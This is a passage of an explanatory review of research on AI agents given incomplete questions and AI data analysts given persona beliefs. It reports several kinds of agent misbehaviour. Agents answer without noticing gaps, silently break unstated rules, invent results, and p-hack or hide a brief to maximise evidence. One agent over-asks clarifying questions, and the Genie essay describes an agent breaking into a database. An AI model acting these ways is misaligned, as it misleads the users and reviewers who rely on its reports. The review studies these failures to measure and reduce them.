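- *Terminology*, meaning the exact technical term or name, was missing from 37%.
- *Preferences*, such as criteria, comparisons or a format for the answer, were missing from 33%.

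About a fifth of the first questions lacked more than one kind of information. Belkin's account would predict missing terminology, since people who don't know a subject well often don't know its vocabulary.

The participants provided only questions that failed at the first attempt, so these proportions describe unsuccessful questions and don't show how often people ask them. Some of the added details may have come from the first report. A researcher who learned the right term from that report could hardly have used it in the original question.

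### Matched pairs of questions

Wen and colleagues then took complete questions from three existing benchmarks and had a language model remove one kind of information, or all of it. For example, "non-aspirin NSAIDs" became "pain relievers". They made 1,922 incomplete versions, checked them by hand, and revised 6% to sound more natural and 8% to obscure the technical terms properly.

To test whether the results resembled real questions, they applied the same procedure to the researchers' final questions and asked GPT-4o to distinguish these artificial versions from the first questions the researchers had typed. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the wording was realistic. However, the versions with every kind of detail removed are probably vaguer than most real questions, since only a fifth of the researchers'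 first questions lacked more than one kind.

The effect of the omission is the average change in score when an agent answers an incomplete version of a question instead of the complete one, with both answers judged against the complete question. On two of the three benchmarks, the score measures how well the answer covers a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that question. The third uses general criteria and a reference answer. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers.

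The judge has to score both answers against the complete question. If the second answer had been scored against the incomplete question, a literal answer could have earned full marks, and the test would have missed the failure it was meant to detect. The complete question stands in for the user's aim here, although it also leaves out why the user wants to know.

### From tonsils to lungs

One of the complete questions was about the main advantages and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps stop bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils removed. DR Tulu's answer scored 0.83 out of 1. It covered control of the bleeding, the reduced need for repeat operations and blood products, the care of children, and when to turn to surgery.

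The incomplete question did not mention tonsillectomy, and DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who were coughing up blood or bleeding in the lungs, with some material on nosebleeds and sinus procedures. It emphasised that in emergencies involving coughed-up blood, the inhaled drug had stopped the bleeding within 30 minutes more often than the intravenous one. This answer scored 0.42 against the complete question.

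A doctor who wanted to update her hospital's guidance on tonsil patients would have received a report that covered the right drug and the right way to give it, but in the wrong patients. An expert who saw only the short question might have written a similar report, but a careful expert would have asked where the patients were bleeding, or at least stated which patients the report covered.

Omissions don't always matter this much. One complete question was about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. DR Tulu's answer scored 1.00 with or without the words about severity, because the evidence it found concerned the more severe cases anyway. But in another question, replacing the name of a worm-trapping species with "a fungus" lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.25. A missing detail therefore lowers the score most when the agent finds different material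 without it. Scores for single pairs of questions are also noisy. The answer to a question about purifying biogas scored 0.59 with the full wording and 0.84 with vaguer terms.

### Lower coverage with equally good citations

Wen and colleagues tested two fairly small models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and a general model, GPT-5.4, which they gave DR Tulu's search tools. The table gives average scores, judged against the complete question. The middle columns cover only questions that contained the relevant kind of detail.

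| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | Scope removed | Terms made vague | All details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| | Tongyi | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| | Tongyi | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
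| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| | Tongyi | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Removing all the details significantly lowered every score, by 28% to 65%. Removing only the scope or only the exact terms usually lowered scores significantly too. Missing preferences lowered scores less, but a rubric that mostly lists content to cover may not penalize an inconvenient format.

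The paper also claims that agents with better scores on complete questions generally lose more when details are missing, but this claim seems weak. On ResearchQA, higher-scoring agents generally lost more points, but they had more to lose, and the best agent lost the smallest share of its score. On ScholarQA-Bench, the best agent lost both the fewest points and the smallest share.

Removing details from the questions did not significantly change the quality of the citations. With complete questions, about 50% of the documents DR Tulu cited supported the claims attached to them, compared with 51% when all details were removed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were about 71% and 69%. Tongyi's reports had no explicit citations to check. Wen and colleagues conclude that incomplete questions do not cause more hallucination (invented content). Their evidence supports this only for claims with a citation,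 because they did not check the others. A user who judged a report by its sources would have had no warning that it addressed a different need.

#### Changes in how the agents searched

The team also compared the agents' search queries. When all details were missing, all three agents switched to another part of the topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents but did not make more use of their contents in later searches.

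When the question was incomplete, fewer of the words in the search queries came from the user's question, and more had no traceable source. The researchers take this to mean that agents fill gaps with what they learned in training. That is plausible, but part of the change would happen anyway, because a shorter question has fewer words to reuse. The measure also can't distinguish a good guess from a bad one. If DR Tulu had correctly guessed "tonsillectomy" and searched for it, the word would have counted as the user's under the complete question but as untraced under the incomplete one.

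Each agent could make at most 15 searches or other tool calls per question. A vaguer question made it spread these calls over a wider topic, leaving fewer for the part the user cared about. The omission model predicts that reports will improve when users name what they care about, and the reports did improve. It also predicts that a larger tool-call budget will help, but Wen and colleagues kept the budget fixed. Their results therefore show that a poor question makes reports worse, but provide no evidence about Goodhart's law.

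### Ask, assume or unaware

No agent can reliably recover a detail that nobody gave it, so a drop in the score is not necessarily the agent's fault. How it responds to the gap is a fairer test. Wen and colleagues sorted the runs into three groups:

- *Ask*: the agent asked the user for clarification instead of answering.
- *Assume*: it recognised the gap, stated an assumption and answered on that basis.
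- *Unaware*: it answered as if nothing were missing.

A language model sorted the responses, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on about 190 of them. "Unaware" was the most common response except in two conditions on DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu stated an assumption slightly more than half the time. When all details were removed, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 13% to 18% of runs, while the two specialised agents did so in 2% or fewer. When only the scope was missing, almost no run included a question.

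In three of the four conditions, the runs that stated an assumption lost more of their score than the unaware runs. The researchers suggest that agents overlook mild gaps, where a plausible guess is often right, and notice serious ones, where any guess is risky.

This may be correct, but they did not test it. The agents decided when to state an assumption, so the answers with stated assumptions and the answers without them came from different questions. If the agents stated assumptions mainly when a question was hard to interpret, doing so could have improved those answers even though they still scored worse as a group. The comparison also pools agents and benchmarks that differed greatly in how often assumptions appeared. A better test would give an agent the same incomplete question twice, once with an instruction to state its assumptions.

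The score also doesn't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption. If the first line of the report on tranexamic acid had stated that it would focus on bleeding in the lungs, the report would have scored no better, but the doctor would have seen the problem right away and asked again.

Wen and colleagues advise users to state the scope and use precise terms, but acknowledge that this may require the knowledge users hoped to get from the agent. Their study did not include closed commercial research products, which may ask clarifying questions more often.

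### Noticing that a question is ambiguous

A system that doesn't ask for clarification may have failed to detect the gap in the question, or it may have detected the gap and answered anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on which of three films the user means. They had ten models answer the questions and, separately, judge whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows results for six of the models without retrieved documents.

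| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. The last column supports the second half of this claim, since every model asked for clarification on fewer than one in twenty ambiguous questions. The first half has weaker support, because some models were poor at identifying which questions needed clarification. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, GPT-4o said yes for most of the ambiguous ones but also for most of the clear ones, and Qwen2.5-14B could barely tell the two apart.

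The instruction to answer may also have discouraged clarifying questions. For a question like the one about Annie, listing all three actresses would be more convenient than asking, but the study counted such a reply as a plain answer.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but most of the models, which already rarely asked for clarification, asked even less often. This matters for research agents because they always have documents to draw on, and relevant documents can make a question look answerable without showing what the user meant.

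*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people, too, rarely asked directly about an unclear reference in conversations about a shared task. They acted on a guess instead, whereas language models sometimes asked. The ambiguities people left unresolved could return later in the conversation and need clarification then. Guessing is riskier for an agent writing a long report, because the user isn't there to correct a wrong guess as the agent works.

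### Asking at the right time

The ten models in that study date from 2025 or earlier and answered short questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on longer work, using 500 real problem reports from software projects. A good report contains error messages and code that help locate the fault. The researchers had GPT-4o write a vaguer summary of each report, then gave the agents either the original or the summary and allowed them to ask questions. A good agent should ask questions only when given a summary.

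Most models could not reliably tell when they needed to ask a question. An agent that always or never asked would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 74% of the time when the prompt merely allowed questions. It asked questions about 8% of the complete reports and failed to ask any about 44% of the summaries. When told that asking was critical to success, it was right 89% of the time. With the same strong prompt, Llama 3.1 asked questions about 93% of the complete reports and 94% of the summaries, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. Telling a system to ask questions can therefore make it ask more often without making it ask at the right time.

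Asking questions helped when agents did it. In a separate experiment, the prompt required agents to ask questions, and another model that had the full report played the user. This improved the agents' success by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54% of its own.

The better agents first looked through the code and then asked about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they gained similar amounts of information. Similarly, a research agent could search the literature first and then ask only about what the user alone knows. DR Tulu could have learned from a search that people use inhaled tranexamic acid for several kinds of bleeding, but only the doctor could say which kind she treated.

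#### Missing goals and missing rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Each model was combined with four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The 48 practical tasks each had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. In one task, a request for a line count became a request for a suitable summary of a file. Each combination of model and harness attempted every version of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

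A run succeeded only if it completed the intended task and obeyed all the intended rules, including any missing from the incomplete version. Agents that asked a question got no reply. To estimate how much a reply would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete task.

| Version of the task | Completed the task | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success if users had replied |
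|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, agents usually did not complete the task, sometimes because they sensibly stopped to ask, so the user would know that something was wrong. When the constraints were missing, agents completed as many tasks as usual but broke the unstated rules almost every time, and a user who looked only at the finished work would have seen no sign of this. The agents also rarely asked questions in these cases, so the user's answers would have changed little.

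The zero in the table is harsh on the agents, since some of the rules may have been impossible to guess. The estimates in the last column are probably optimistic, because they assume that asking one question recovers everything that was missing, and the studies of objectives suggest that many users could not supply all of it.

How often an agent asked questions depended heavily on the harness. Agents asked in an average of 26.6% of incomplete runs with a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A developer may be able to make an agent ask much more often by changing the harness, without retraining the model. Success on complete tasks was also a poor guide to success on incomplete ones. The two GPT models had the highest success rates on complete tasks and the lowest on incomplete ones. Anyone who chooses an agent by its score on carefully written questions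 could pick the wrong one for ordinary users.

#### Answers that did not help

A reply can also leave the user worse off. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from her current account and leaves her overdrawn. Sikes and Sreedharan built 500 planning puzzles with a similar structure. In each, a model was given some of a person's goals and the plan the person expected, and had to work out the remaining goals.

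No model asked a question unprompted, but the instructions told them to name the goals, which gave them little reason to ask. The researchers then prompted the models to ask questions and had another model answer as the person. Gemma 4 then completely solved 42% of the block-stacking puzzles, up from 13%, but Qwen 3.5's share of completely solved planetary rover puzzles fell from 52% to 37%.

After the exchange, both models more often named goals that the person did not have. This was partly because the simulated person sometimes gave false or confusing replies. At other times it listed the goals outright, which made the puzzle much easier. These results are therefore a poor guide to how much real users' replies would help, but they show that a model can ask a question, receive a reply and still misunderstand what the person wants.

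### Training models to ask

If prompts work unevenly, training might work better. Su and Cardie suspect that current training discourages questions because human raters reward replies that look helpful. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the shop manager: "The city-centre branch, with £2.1 million" and "What do you need the figure for?" The first looks more helpful because it appears complete, while the second doesn't yet give her an answer.

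Sikes and Sreedharan point to a 2024 method by Zhang, Knox and Choi for teaching models to ask questions on their own. The method judges a reply partly by the later turns of the conversation. Suppose that half the managers who type the sales question want to award a prize and half want to hire staff. The immediate answer serves only the first half, but asking first and then answering accordingly could serve nearly everyone. A judge who considers only the next reply would prefer the immediate answer, while one who considers how the conversation is likely to end could prefer the question.

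None of the four benchmark studies trained a model this way. Their gains came from prompts that required the model to ask questions, or from estimates, so they indicate how much good questions might help but not how much of that benefit training would deliver. Wen and colleagues expect suitable training examples for research agents to be hard to find, because each would have to combine a long search with a well-timed question to the user.

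### The Genie coefficient

A developer who trains a system to ask clarifying questions also needs a way to tell whether it now interprets requests more accurately. In July 2026, Schneier on Security published a proposal by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan for a measure they call the Genie coefficient. It would measure the gap between what a reasonable person would have taken a user's request to mean and what the AI system did.

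The essay describes two kinds of genie that an AI agent can resemble. A Dionysus genie misreads the request, as when someone asks for coffee and gets a coffee plantation. A golem genie achieves the right goal but does damage on the way, for instance by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat. A benchmark for these failures would give agents realistic tools and tempting shortcuts, and would repeat the same request in contexts that call for different actions. It would focus on an agent's worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause.

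Schneier and Raghavan warn against measuring genie behaviour in isolation, because a model could score perfectly "by stalling, refusing, or drowning the user in clarifying questions" without doing any work. Llama 3.1 came close to this in Ambig-SWE, where it asked about nearly everything. Ambig-SWE guards against this by counting unnecessary questions as errors, and AM-BENCH gives an agent no credit for success until it completes the task.

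Ambig-SWE tested part of whether an AI system does what its user means in 2025, and AM-BENCH now comes fairly close to the benchmark the essay proposes, so the essay's claim that no major benchmark measures this goes too far. AM-BENCH varies the information in the same task, tests models in different harnesses, and scores finished work separately from compliance with the rules. An agent that completed its task but broke an unstated rule behaved much like a golem genie, provided a reasonable person would have known the rule. The essay's proposal mainly adds weighting by harm and human judgment about what was reasonable. It does not yet include a formula or any results.

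As with the city-centre branch, the reasonable-person standard might excuse DR Tulu's report on the lungs, but the report left the doctor without guidance for her tonsil patients. A benchmark can detect that failure only if it includes her aim and scores the answer against it, as Wen and colleagues did by keeping the complete question.

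## One hypothesis given to many AI analysts

When a question lacks a detail, a research agent fills the gap by choosing what to search for. An AI system that analyses data fills similar gaps by choosing variables, a sample and a statistical model. Many defensible choices can lead to opposite conclusions. An agent can now try a hundred combinations in about fifteen minutes, so data analysis is a good place to look for the effects of optimisation pressure.

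### From a question to a specification

Suppose someone asks, "Does this drug work?" An analyst first turns the question into a *hypothesis*, a claim that data could count against, such as "Patients on the drug improve more than patients on a placebo." The analyst then chooses the *estimand*, the exact quantity to estimate, and finally a *specification*, one complete set of choices about variables, sample, controls, model and test. Part of the person's aim can get lost at any of these steps.

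Choosing the estimand is the easiest step to overlook. In a hypothetical trial, 100 patients receive the drug and another 100 receive a placebo. Of the patients on the drug, 60 keep taking it and improve by 12 points on average. The other 40 stop, perhaps because of side effects, and improve by 2. The placebo patients improve by 5.

| What the person wants to know | Average improvement, drug | Average improvement, placebo | Effect |
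|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if doctors prescribe the drug to patients like these? | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| What would the drug do if nobody stopped taking it? | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The 8 is the average for everyone assigned the drug, (60 × 12 + 40 × 2)/100. Either number could be given in answer to "Does it work?", but a health service deciding whether to pay for the drug needs the first estimand, because some of its patients will also stop taking it. A company developing a version with fewer side effects may need the second.

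The 7-point estimate depends on the assumption that the patients who stopped would have done as well as the rest. If they would have improved by only 6 points, the drug group would have averaged 9.6 and the effect would be 4.6. We can't tell from the trial, because those patients didn't finish the treatment. The 3-point estimate doesn't require this assumption, because random assignment made the two groups comparable. An analyst who prefers the easiest number to defend will therefore report 3, even to the company that needed the 7-point estimate.

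Drug regulators addressed this problem in a 2019 guideline, ICH E9(R1), by asking those who run a trial to specify the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary measure and how the estimand deals with events such as stopping the drug. In *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart similarly called on social scientists to state the target quantity, and the people it concerns, without referring to any statistical model. Otherwise a researcher may report a regression coefficient without knowing which question it answers.

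### Twenty-nine teams and their automated successors

Human analysts disagree even when they share a dataset and a hypothesis. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams examined whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call the many reasonable analysis choices that lead to such different results a "garden of forking paths".

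Studies with dozens of human teams take months or years to organise. Bertran and colleagues used AI agents instead, and gave each one a dataset, a hypothesis and an estimand.

| Data | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Football referees | Dark-skinned players are more likely to receive red cards | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card |
| Randomised trial of AI coding tools | AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer | Ratio of typical completion times with and without AI |
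| US election surveys | People who watch more TV news have policy views that match their stated ideology more closely | Standardised coefficient of TV news in a regression on the mismatch |

The agents ran on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent also received one of five *personas*, which described the attitude it should adopt. Some agents were told to be neutral, some to suspect that the hypothesis was false, and some to be convinced that it was true. A fourth group was told to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support. The fifth group had the same task, but was also told to maximise the evidence by any means and not to mention this in the report.

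In early tests, some agents invented results, and others repeated the published red-card findings from memory. A separate AI auditor therefore read the full record of each run, including the code. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

Agents with the same data, hypothesis and estimand still disagreed, sometimes even about the direction of the effect. Runs with the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the sceptical one, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset.

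This gap is weak evidence about the effect of belief, because the most confirmation-seeking agents were explicitly told to find support. The sceptical and convinced personas had no such instruction, and the difference between them was modest. Most of the shift came from telling the agent which result to look for.

The audit narrowed the gap but did not close it. The auditor rejected 53% and 57% of runs by the two confirmation-seeking personas, compared with 21% to 23% for the others. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it rejected only 18% of runs by the same model, compared with 26% to 48% for the other three models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but the auditor may also have been lenient towards work that resembled its own.

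Specifying the estimand did not remove all ambiguity about the target either. The red-card estimand is an "adjusted" difference, but it does not specify what to adjust for. Adjusting for playing position means comparing defenders with defenders, for example. Without that adjustment, the estimate also includes any difference that arises because players with different skin tones tend to play in different positions. Someone who wants to know about referees' decisions probably needs to adjust for position, while someone who wants to know which players lose more matches to suspension may need the estimate without that adjustment.

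### Ten rounds of search

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded how such disagreements develop during an analysis. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

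For each question, the researchers wrote two personas with opposing beliefs. One persona, for example, held that immigration laws should be much tougher and that immigration generally undermines support for welfare. The researchers told every persona to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any of them to find a particular result. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 were assigned to each persona. Each agent fitted ten specifications per round for ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. It then chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding.

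On all four questions, agents with opposing personas reported different results. For immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with human researchers from an earlier study, which had given the same survey data to 73 teams. Of these teams, 42 had a known stance on immigration. The teams estimated the change in support for welfare when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams were 2.8 percentage points apart. The agents' estimates were 2.0 points apart, or 72% of the human gap before rounding.

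The average z-statistics of the two groups of agents were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the two groups of human teams. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 usually count as statistically significant. A reader who judged the findings by their significance would have had more reason to trust the agents' opposing conclusions than the humans'.

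#### How the gap grew

In the first round, agents with opposing personas produced nearly identical results on every question. Their results diverged over later rounds, and the gap widened again when the agents chose their main findings. So the agents searched in different places and also picked results that suited their personas.

The immigration analyses show how the agents did the first of these. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative effects on support for welfare, while those that used the rate of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had about twice the odds of using the rate of arrivals as agents with the other persona.

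Agents also interpreted similar results differently. Two found a similar small negative association when they pooled all the countries. The agent with the anti-immigration persona treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and decided to look at changes within each country instead. Either response would look reasonable in a published paper.

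This resembles Goodhart's law more closely than the studies of search terms, patients and research agents, because those mostly compared different inputs at one level of effort, while here the researchers could see what happened as the search continued. Agreement with an informed belief can be a reasonable proxy for being right, since surprising results are often mistakes. But as the agents kept searching, their results reflected the assigned belief more and more, even though the data stayed the same.

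Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare, so a growing gap doesn't show which group's answers got worse, or by how much. The gap may also have grown because the instructions reminded the agents of their perspective at the start of every round. The reminder in round 1 produced almost no gap, but ten reminders may have a larger effect than one. An experiment that varied the number of rounds and the reminders independently could separate their effects.

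#### A dataset with nothing to find

To test whether the gap depended on a real pattern in the data, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years. This removed any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare, so the correct answer was no effect. AI analysts with opposing personas still reported opposing results, with an average gap of 0.8 percentage points.

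The two groups' averages could not both be correct, so the agents' choices must have produced at least this gap. This is the study's clearest evidence that a search guided by belief can lead away from the truth. Scoring every round against the known answer of zero would directly test Goodhart's law.

However, the gap was only two-fifths as large as with the real data. This suggests that both analytic choices and a signal in the data contribute to the divergence, although Miao and colleagues conclude that it comes from analytic choices alone. Real data give an agent more to choose from than noise does, because they contain many patterns, such as the contrast between established immigrant populations and new arrivals.

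#### Why reviewers passed both sides

Another AI agent checked the statistical tests and sometimes repaired them. A reviewer running GPT-5.4 then judged the 160 final analyses and passed 137 (86%), without favouring either persona. Human reviewers with advanced statistical training also judged a sample of 40 analyses, and a majority of these reviewers passed 31.

These reviews are less reassuring than they seem from the pass rates. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), but two reviewers who each pass most analyses would agree on roughly 60% to 70% by chance. The human reviewers did not agree closely with one another either.

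Even a perfect reviewer would have missed the main problem. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification, much like the methods section of a paper, and had to decide whether a competent researcher could defend it. The summary omitted the 99 other specifications the agent had fitted.

### Whether a belief is enough to shift the results

*P-hacking* means trying analyses until one is statistically significant and then reporting only that one. At the usual threshold, each test of an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of a false positive, so a researcher who runs twenty independent tests has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

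In a 2026 working paper, Asher and colleagues tested whether Claude Code and Codex p-hack. They ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused a plain request for significant results. According to Miao and colleagues, other explicit prompts got agents to inflate their estimates, while suggesting a direction made only a modest difference. The study is therefore weak support for the broader claim that AI research systems often p-hack without human direction, though others have cited it as evidence for that claim.

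Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration data as Miao and colleagues and found an even smaller effect of belief. An anti-immigration persona changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or their verdicts on the hypothesis. An explicit instruction to look for support raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour of the hypothesis from 10% to 90%. Its estimates hardly changed, but it had stopped applying a rule for turning them into a verdict.

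| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| Persona's belief | The hypothesis is probably false, or true | Strong views on one side or the other of the debate | Anti-immigration |
| Search | Left to the agent | Ten rounds of ten specifications, with reminders of the persona | Left to the agent |
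| Result compared | One main estimate and a verdict | One estimate chosen from 100 | Many estimates and a verdict |
| Effect of belief alone | Modest | Large | None on average estimates or verdicts |
| Effect of an instruction to find support | Large | Not tested | Large for Claude Code's verdicts |

The studies most likely disagree because Miao and colleagues required the AI analysts to search at length and then choose a single result. Their first round showed almost no gap, much like the other studies. The amount of searching can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code fitted an average of 53 specifications per run for Alizadeh and colleagues even with a neutral prompt. But that study compared the full set of estimates, and picking one favourable estimate out of 100 can shift the reported result much further than the average shifts.

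The gap between two opposed personas will usually be about twice the gap between one of them and a neutral agent, so the size of a reported effect depends on which comparison a study uses. A study that counts yes-or-no verdicts could also miss small shifts in an estimate, because these may leave the verdict unchanged.

The agents' freedom to choose the estimand is a weaker explanation for the gap. When Miao and colleagues required every agent to estimate the effect of the number of immigrants on a combined score for welfare support, the personas still produced a similar gap. Miao and colleagues also found a gap with Codex running GPT-5.4. The newest models in the table might be less influenced by a belief, but nobody has tested them in the same ten rounds.

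The practical difference may be small for someone using an AI analyst. A person who writes "I'm sure that understaffing is costing us sales" has stated a belief, which may have little effect on a single analysis. If they then reject ten results in a row, asking for another approach each time, they have done both the searching and the selecting themselves.

### Reporting the whole distribution

The most direct remedy is to report all the acceptable analyses instead of one. Statisticians call this a *multiverse analysis*, and a chart that orders the estimates from lowest to highest is a *specification curve*. Researchers used to list the alternatives by hand, which took a lot of work and limited the curve to analyses that one team could think of. AI agents can produce the list as they search.

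For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues pooled the specifications from the two opposing personas and a neutral one. After review, 4,392 specifications remained, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the typical confidence interval of a single analysis. A confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of people, so a reader of any one analysis would have greatly underestimated how uncertain the answer was.

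The curve also shows which choices affect the result. Using only the methods and sample of each analysis, a statistical model would correctly rank a randomly chosen positive result above a randomly chosen negative one 92% of the time. An editor could use this to ask an author why they made the choices that favour their conclusion.

Bertran and colleagues also used AI analysts to test a published finding. They gave the agents one human red-card team's documented methods and let the agents depart from those methods where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the original, so the choices the team had not documented made little difference. If the estimates had been widely scattered, the curve would have shown which details the team needed to specify. The researchers also recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data, because a prompt can steer the results.

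*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) raises the main objection, which is that someone has to decide which specifications to include, so a researcher can choose a favourable set of analyses just as they can choose a single favourable one. A fixed procedure for generating the set makes this harder, but the researcher can still adjust the prompts, models and review criteria.

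Reporting a distribution of estimates also would not have revealed the change in Claude Code's verdicts, because its estimates stayed almost the same. A rule fixed in advance would have helped, such as calling the hypothesis supported only if four of six estimates are negative and significant.

A wrong estimand is harder to detect. If 200 agents all estimate the effect of the drug on everyone assigned to it, their results may cluster tightly around 3 points. The company wanted to know what the effect would be if nobody stopped taking it, but could easily think the answer is reliable because the agents agree, and more analyses of the same quantity would only make it more confident.

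### The m-value

Readers can also use a distribution to check how unusual a reported result is. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value* (m for multiverse) for this purpose. It measures how extreme the result is compared with those from other analyses that someone could reasonably have run on the same data, whereas an ordinary p-value measures how often a fixed analysis would produce a result this extreme if there were no effect.

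The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares: the share of acceptable analyses with results at or below the reported one, and the share with results at or above it. Suppose a consultant tells the shop manager that one extra employee raises a branch's sales by £9,000 a month. AI agents then run 200 acceptable analyses of the same data, and three give £9,000 or more. That is 1.5%, which doubles to an m-value of 0.03. If the consultant had said £4,000, and 80 of the analyses had given at least that much, the m-value would be 0.80.

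The low value means that few other reasonable analyses support an effect as large as the one the consultant claims, so the manager should ask how the consultant arrived at it. The value doesn't mean that the claim has a 3% chance of being true. If people reported analyses picked at random from the pool, about 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05.

Of 897 specifications that the human immigration teams reported, 13.5% were below 0.05. Among the statistically significant specifications, 40% were below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

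It is also consistent with humans and agents using different methods. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, and those specifications could have given unusual results without anyone selecting them. The 897 specifications also came from only 42 teams, so one team with an unusual approach could contribute many extreme values. The test of whether the m-values were evenly spread treated each specification as a separate draw, so its very small p-values probably overstate the evidence.

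The m-value depends on the pool of analyses, which depends on the agents and their prompts. Replacing Claude Code with Codex changed little. For 93% of the human results, the m-values from the two pools fell on the same side of 0.05. This is encouraging, though the two AI systems could have the same blind spots. The pool for the immigration question cost only about $100, and other researchers could reuse it for any claim about the same data and question.

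However, when the pool mixes estimands, the right answer can get a low m-value. Suppose 195 of 200 analyses of the drug trial estimate the effect on everyone assigned the drug, with results close to 3, and five estimate the effect if nobody had stopped taking it, with results close to 7. The company needs the second effect, but an estimate near 7 would have an m-value of about 0.05 or less, while an estimate near 3 would look typical.

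The immigration pool probably has this problem too. Asking how people react to living in a country with many immigrants calls for a different estimate than asking how they react to a sudden rise in arrivals. An extreme result may come from selective reporting or from a less common question. To tell which, a reader should compare the result only with analyses that have the same estimand.

### Preregistration against a later model

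*Preregistration* limits the search instead of measuring its effects. Before collecting data, researchers publish their hypothesis, methods and rules for excluding data, so they can't adjust the methods to suit the results.

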